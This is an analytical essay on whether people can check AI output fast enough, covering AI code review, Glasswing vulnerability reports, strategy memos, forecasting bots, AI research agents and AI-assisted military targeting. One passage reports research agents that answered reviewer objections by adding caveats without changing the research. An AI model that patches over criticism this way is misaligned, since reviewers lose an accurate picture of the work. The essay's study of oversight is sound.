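Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. But false alarms also teach people to ignore the reviewer. If that effect raises the extra loss from each false alarm from ten minutes to the equivalent of an hour, the threshold rises to 54%, and the AI reviewer should leave out many comments that might be right.

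This makes sense for an adviser whose comments people are free to ignore, but it would be risky to treat a lack of comments from the reviewer as approval, as Trębacz and colleagues warn. During training, when no person has to read the warnings, they prefer an oversensitive checker that catches as many mistakes as possible. An office might similarly want a quiet setting for comments to a busy manager and a strict one for deciding which memos can skip human review.

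OpenAI's experience supports the optimists on how much computation checking needs. Its reviewer needed little because showing that a proposed change is wrong may take only one well-aimed test, while writing a correct change often means searching through many possibilities. The reviewer did better when it could open the rest of the program and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. These abilities take extra time and computation, but they raise both precision and recall, which is another argument for the deep check of a memo.

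Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes. They give no figure, and OpenAI's coding models were improving during the same period, so the reviewer may account for only part of the drop. All of this evidence dates from late 2025, and newer models may be better at both writing and reviewing code.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

A good AI checker can overwhelm the people who have to act on its findings. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, many of whom are volunteers, and publishes a ledger of what happens to those reports.

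By early November, 217 flaws in the ledger were marked as fixed, and Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to maintainers. The count comes from the security firm VulnCheck, whose criticism Poireault (2026) covers in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. In September, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity had counted 202 fixes, as he reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). In about two months, Anthropic's models had found almost 12,000 more candidate flaws, while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

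Findings also wait in an earlier queue to be confirmed as real. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of the candidates, about a sixth, by 2 November. They had examined 5,008 by 26 August, so they reviewed about 20 a day between those dates. At that rate, reviewing the remaining candidates would take more than four years, even if the models found nothing new.

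The reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they examined, which suggests that the model is a good checker, but maintainers have sometimes been less impressed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. Some of those 19 may have been ordinary bugs with no security risk, but someone still had to read each report to decide. Another 1,654 of Anthropic's findings were duplicates.

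The ledger probably makes the shortage of fixes look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's claims with Anthropic's own figures and found only some of the claims justified. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may quietly fix flaws in their own products, which the ledger doesn't include. The ledger may also be out of date. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had confirmed fixes for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws by the end of November, nearly three times the earlier count but still only about one in eight.

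Control over the code matters too. The 18,000 issues that Anthropic says it fixed were in its own systems, where it didn't have to wait for outside maintainers. An AI model could also write the repairs for open-source programs, but the same maintainers would have to review each one as another pull request.

An office could face the same limit. If a checking model finds ten weaknesses in a strategy memo and the manager has time to resolve only two, the other eight stay in the memo.

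### How far code resembles advice

Code is easier to check than business advice in that a computer can run it. A test can show within seconds that a program gives the wrong answer, even if neither the model that wrote the code nor the model that reviewed it detected a mistake. Teams can repeat the test after every change, and they can often restore the previous version if something goes wrong. A company can't repeatedly test its entry into the Brazilian market before deciding whether to go ahead, and it can't restore its previous finances if the entry fails.

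Code is also harder to check than a memo for other reasons. A change has to fit a program that may have grown for decades, and one of Newman and colleagues' interviewees worked in a repository with more than 22,000 projects. A single wrong character can break the program, whereas a memo's recommendation may still be sound if a figure is wrong. Most code reviewers also need to know the program already, but any competent analyst could check a memo's sales figures against the company's accounts. AI might therefore take over the factual checks in a memo more easily than it takes over code review, so the delays in software aren't a minimum for every kind of advice.

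Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to other fields, where AI is less advanced. The delays and extra labour will probably differ in size in those fields, but they may have the same cause, because human work can lag behind AI drafting in any field.

The work left to people in software has also become more like judging advice. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. More than half (56%) were putting more effort into checking that a change addressed the right problem, which no test can establish. A feature can work perfectly even though nobody needs it, as the new apps with few users may illustrate. Deciding whether to build a feature is a small strategic decision, and it takes people time even at companies with excellent automatic tests.

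The steady number of bug reports is the most reassuring result from software, but also the hardest to apply to advice. When software fails, someone is usually annoyed enough to complain. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed one problem but would have caused another in how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed the new problem only after accepting the change. When a flawed memo keeps a company out of a market, nobody has a failure to report, because the company never sees the profits it would have made.

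Software teams also had reviewers, tests and detailed logs long before AI began writing their code. Their reviews got slower because people were still reading the work. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change careers usually has no reviewer, so flawed advice reaches them immediately and there is no review delay to measure.

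## Strategic advice, where no answer key exists

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can't fully check a strategy before a company tries it. Suppose a company that makes household water filters asks an AI model whether to start selling them in Brazil. The model writes a memo recommending it, based on 60 claims: 35 facts, 10 calculations, 10 forecasts and 5 value judgments.

| Claims | Example | How to test it | When the answer comes |
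|---|---|---|---|
| 35 facts | The import duty on water filters | Look it up in the tariff schedule | Within minutes |
| 10 calculations | The company breaks even at 400,000 filters | Redo the arithmetic | Within seconds |
| 10 forecasts | The largest local rival won't cut its prices | Wait | After months or years |
| 5 value judgments | A higher average profit is worth the risk of a loss | Ask the people who must decide | When they make up their minds |

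A checking model that can open the sources could test most of the 45 facts and calculations in a few minutes, for about a dollar. Only facts that nobody wrote down, such as what a distributor promised over the phone, would be hard to check.

Some of the facts also involve an unstated forecast. The memo may give the correct import duty, but the profit calculation applies that rate for five years, which assumes that Brazil won't change it.

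Extra computing power can't settle the forecasts today. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, note that nobody has worked out how to turn a claim such as "this drug target is promising" into a formal statement that a program can check. The forecast about the rival is precise enough for a program to check easily, but only once the prices exist. The value judgments may never have a true or false answer, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* excludes such statements from its guarantees.

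### Why 45 passed checks may say little

Entering Brazil costs the company $12 million. The memo forecasts sales of 750,000 filters over five years at $30 profit each, or $22.5 million, which leaves $10.5 million after the entry cost. If the rival cuts its prices and the company has to match them, it earns only $6 per filter and loses $7.5 million overall. The memo puts the chance of a price cut at 20%, so the average profit is $6.9 million.

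The memo also leaves out the option of licensing a Brazilian manufacturer to make the filters. The manufacturer would pay $5 million over five years, and the company would risk nothing. The table shows how the best choice depends on the chance of a price cut.

| Chance of a price cut | Average profit from entering | Profit from licensing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $6.9 million | $5 million | Enter |
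| 40% | $3.3 million | $5 million | License |
| 60% | −$0.3 million | $5 million | License |

Entering is better than staying out if the chance of a price cut is below 58%, but better than licensing only if that chance is below 31%. All 45 facts and calculations could be correct in every row of the table.

The company can learn much more from a failed check than from a passed one. If the memo has the import duty wrong and the true rate adds $16 to the cost of each filter, the company loses $1.5 million even without a price cut. If the duty is right, the company avoids that loss but could still lose money for other reasons.

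How much the company learns from 45 passed checks depends on what usually makes recommendations bad. Suppose 60% of the model's recommendations are sound, and memos with sound recommendations pass all 45 checks 90% of the time. If most bad recommendations come from poor forecasts or missing options, memos with bad recommendations might pass 80% of the time. Passing would then raise the chance that a recommendation is sound from 60% to 63%. If most bad recommendations come from wrong facts, and memos with bad recommendations pass only 30% of the time, passing would raise that chance to 82%. The company could get a rough idea of which case it is in by reviewing what went wrong in its past failures.

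Splitting a memo into separate claims can also weaken the check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and their combined verdict was unreliable.

A checking model could look for missing options by making its own list before it reads the memo. If the list includes licensing, anyone can see that the memo doesn't mention it. But if the list omits licensing too, the manager receives a memo with 45 passed checks and no objections.

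### Testing forecasts before they come true

The easiest test of the memo's forecasts is whether they are consistent with each other. If the memo gives a 70% chance of selling at least 100,000 filters in the third year, it can't consistently give an 80% chance of selling at least 150,000. As with the consistency floor, though, consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

Another test is the forecaster's track record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the forecaster only predicted that the sun would rise, so the only useful comparison is with other forecasters.

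Forecasters usually give probabilities, which need a scoring rule. One common rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that a price cut has a 40% chance but writes 20% to make the plan look better. The forecaster should expect a score of 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.28, compared with 0.24 for writing 40%. Statisticians call a rule *strictly proper* if, as here, forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe.

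Reddy M and Karmakar propose training AI models to state their reasoning as a series of probabilities, with rewards determined by later events. In one of their experiments, a small model trained on actual outcomes cut the error in an AI judge's estimates by 59%, while showing outcomes to the judge made its estimates worse. Those outcomes came from running computer programs, so they were available almost immediately.

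A company has to wait much longer to build a record. Suppose ordinary forecasters get 60% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question right, and the company wants to know whether its model gets 70% right. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive, it needs about 140 resolved forecasts. If it produces one market-entry memo a year, with ten forecasts in each, collecting them would take 14 years, and the company would probably have replaced the model many times by then. The record would also have gaps, because if the company chooses licensing, nobody learns how many filters it would have sold itself.

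### AI forecasters against professionals

A company can build a record faster by testing the model on other people's questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the forecasting website asks AI models most of its open questions and scores their forecasts as the questions resolve. It also runs tournaments in which developers' forecasting bots compete with one another and with professional forecasters.

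The best bots have nearly caught up with professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

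Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot. Adding more forecasting bots made the team much worse, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. A company therefore needs the bots' track records to choose good ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another benchmark. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records. On some of ForecastBench's questions, though, forecasters see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, so a model can score well by staying close to that price. There is no such market for a private company's water filter sales.

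These tests also cover short periods. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) covers the spring tournament, where typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The questions resolved within about five months. If Metaculus had started a five-year version in summer 2026, the results would arrive in 2031.

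The company doesn't have to wait that long to use good forecasters. It could ask several of them how likely a price cut is, without showing them the memo. If they say 40% instead of 20%, licensing looks better, and the company finds this out in days. The disagreement doesn't show who is right, and even the outcome is weak evidence. If the rival cuts its prices, that favours the 40% forecast over the 20% one by only two to one.

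### When nobody has written the question

Forecasting tournaments provide precise questions to answer, but a strategist also has to decide which options to investigate and when to give up on one. AI research requires similar judgment, and experts can assess the results within weeks.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when new data no longer resembles a model's training data. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus money for other computing. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

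The agents did the engineering almost unaided. They surveyed earlier research, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main problem was judgment. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and spent less than half of their model budget. In the project on detecting changes in data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". In a strategy memo, it would be the same leap to consider two ways into Brazil and conclude that there is no better one.

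The checking seemed to go better than the research. The agents' AI reviewer, which saw only the finished draft, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. However, it mixed the fatal problems with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

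Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, but they can't establish how accurate the reviewer was. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

The study covered only two questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but developers have since released stronger models than the two in the study.

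### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. They cite the study with the two rejected papers, but all three worked on it, so it isn't independent support. The study also measured performance at only one point in time, so it can't show that the gap is growing.

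Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers more direct evidence. He compares *task horizons*, meaning the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. But real work includes many tasks with clear results, so the difference may be due more to messy working conditions than to judgment.

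There is also evidence of rapid progress on open-ended tasks. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models' test designs were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also finds improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

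A separate METR study looked at how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its findings: capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, AI's research work probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Such a speed-up would be surprising if poor judgment severely limited AI's contribution to research, though people may still be making the most important choices. Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

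Forecasting may be the best counterexample to the growing gap. It requires judgment under uncertainty, and no program can check a forecast on the day a model makes it, yet forecasting bots closed nearly all of a 20-point gap in about a year. So slow feedback doesn't prevent AI from improving. Unlike most strategy, though, forecasting has a clear question and an outcome that everyone can eventually see.

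### Checkers that disagree about values

Two checking models can agree on every number in the Brazil memo and still reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. Suppose one must maximise average profit. It approves entry, because an average profit of $6.9 million is more than the $5 million from licensing. The other must reject any plan with more than a 10% chance of losing $5 million. It rejects entry, because the company has a 20% chance of losing $7.5 million.

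Taking a vote among more models wouldn't help. If nobody specifies how much risk the company accepts, each model has to assume something, and they may all agree only because their developers trained them to make similar assumptions. The measurements of shared error don't apply here either, because errors can only be counted when there is a right answer.

Researchers can create a right answer by fixing the goal in advance. In the investment scenario that Wachowiak and colleagues used to test AI warnings, participants had to maximise returns, which made one fund the correct choice. A real investor might reasonably prefer a fund that earns less but never loses a fifth of its value in a year.

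A checker therefore needs instructions on whose values to apply, and people inside one company may want different things. The manager who would run the Brazilian business may get a promotion if the company expands, while the shareholders would bear most of a loss. Staff at home might care most about whether the expansion threatens their jobs. If the manager writes the checker's instructions, the checker may follow them correctly and still approve a plan that the shareholders would have refused.

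The board could write down its limits before anyone drafts the memo, such as the largest loss it would accept and how likely that loss could be. Checking the plan against those limits then mostly requires arithmetic and forecasts. This works less well when people don't know what they want until they see the options. In that case, the checker could instead tell the board that, compared with licensing, entering earns $1.9 million more on average but carries a one-in-five chance of losing $7.5 million. The board could then decide whether that is a good trade.

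### Time pressure in the Iran war

A company can usually take another week to decide whether to enter a market, but military commanders often believe they can't wait, and a wrong decision can kill people. In November 2026, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported on Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

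A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but people could still have checked them all. Checking each for 30 minutes would take 500 hours, or one day for 21 people working around the clock. Planners may also have checked many of the targets before the war began. But 30 minutes may be far too short to find out who uses a building now.

Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. These causes would need different remedies. If the records were out of date, a second model reading the same records would probably have approved the target too. A useful check would have needed newer evidence, such as a recent image or a report from someone nearby. If somebody ignored a warning, a check had worked, and more checks would have helped only if people acted on them.

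Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Palantir has a commercial interest in that answer, and officials may find it easier to blame software than colleagues. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A person could make that decision after an hour of careful work or after glancing at a screen for a few seconds.

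The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Without them, the public can't tell whether AI selected or prioritised the school, what the people who approved the strike saw, or whether they had time to question it. The same outdated records could have led to the same strike without AI. The case shows how fast an AI-assisted system can produce decisions for people to approve, but it doesn't yet show that this speed caused the deaths.

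### When checks can't keep up

The simplest remedy is to delay the decision. If the filter company could learn in advance whether its rival would cut prices, it could license if the rival would and enter if not, earning an average of $9.4 million instead of $6.9 million. By the rule for when a check pays, the company should therefore wait if waiting would settle the question and cost less than $2.5 million. But the rival might cut its prices only in response to the launch, in which case even years of waiting might not settle the question.

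A small, reversible step may reveal more. Suppose the company can spend $1 million on a trial, selling filters in one city, and the rival reacts as it would to a national launch. Running the trial first leaves the company $1.5 million better off on average than launching nationally right away. But if the rival ignores a trial that small, the company will have spent $1 million on false reassurance.

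Checking a sample suits an office that makes many similar decisions. For a single market entry, a reviewer could sample only the memo's own claims, and picking those at random would waste most of the effort. A checking model could instead recalculate the profit with each claim changed and show the reviewer which changes would reverse the recommendation. The reviewer could then focus on claims such as the rival's likely response rather than on facts that hardly affect the result.

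Sampling is much less suitable for military strikes. Checking 50 of 1,000 targets would give commanders an estimate of the error rate, but it wouldn't protect people near the other 950, and nobody can reverse a strike. Commanders could carefully check every target that their records place near a school or hospital, but they would still miss a school that isn't in the records.

Competitors could also agree to slow down together. In the earlier example of two firms bidding for a contract, each was $345 worse off when both skipped the check, so both would gain by agreeing to do it. But a firm that secretly skipped the check while its rival kept to the agreement would gain $1,000 in expected business and lose the check's $345 benefit, leaving it $655 ahead. If audits catch one violation in four, the penalty has to exceed $2,620 to make cheating unprofitable.

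Competition law may forbid rivals from making such an agreement privately. The client could achieve much the same by refusing to open any bid before a fixed date, which removes the reward for finishing early. Armies at war have no client to set a date, so governments would have to agree on limits before the fighting starts and find a way to check each other's compliance.
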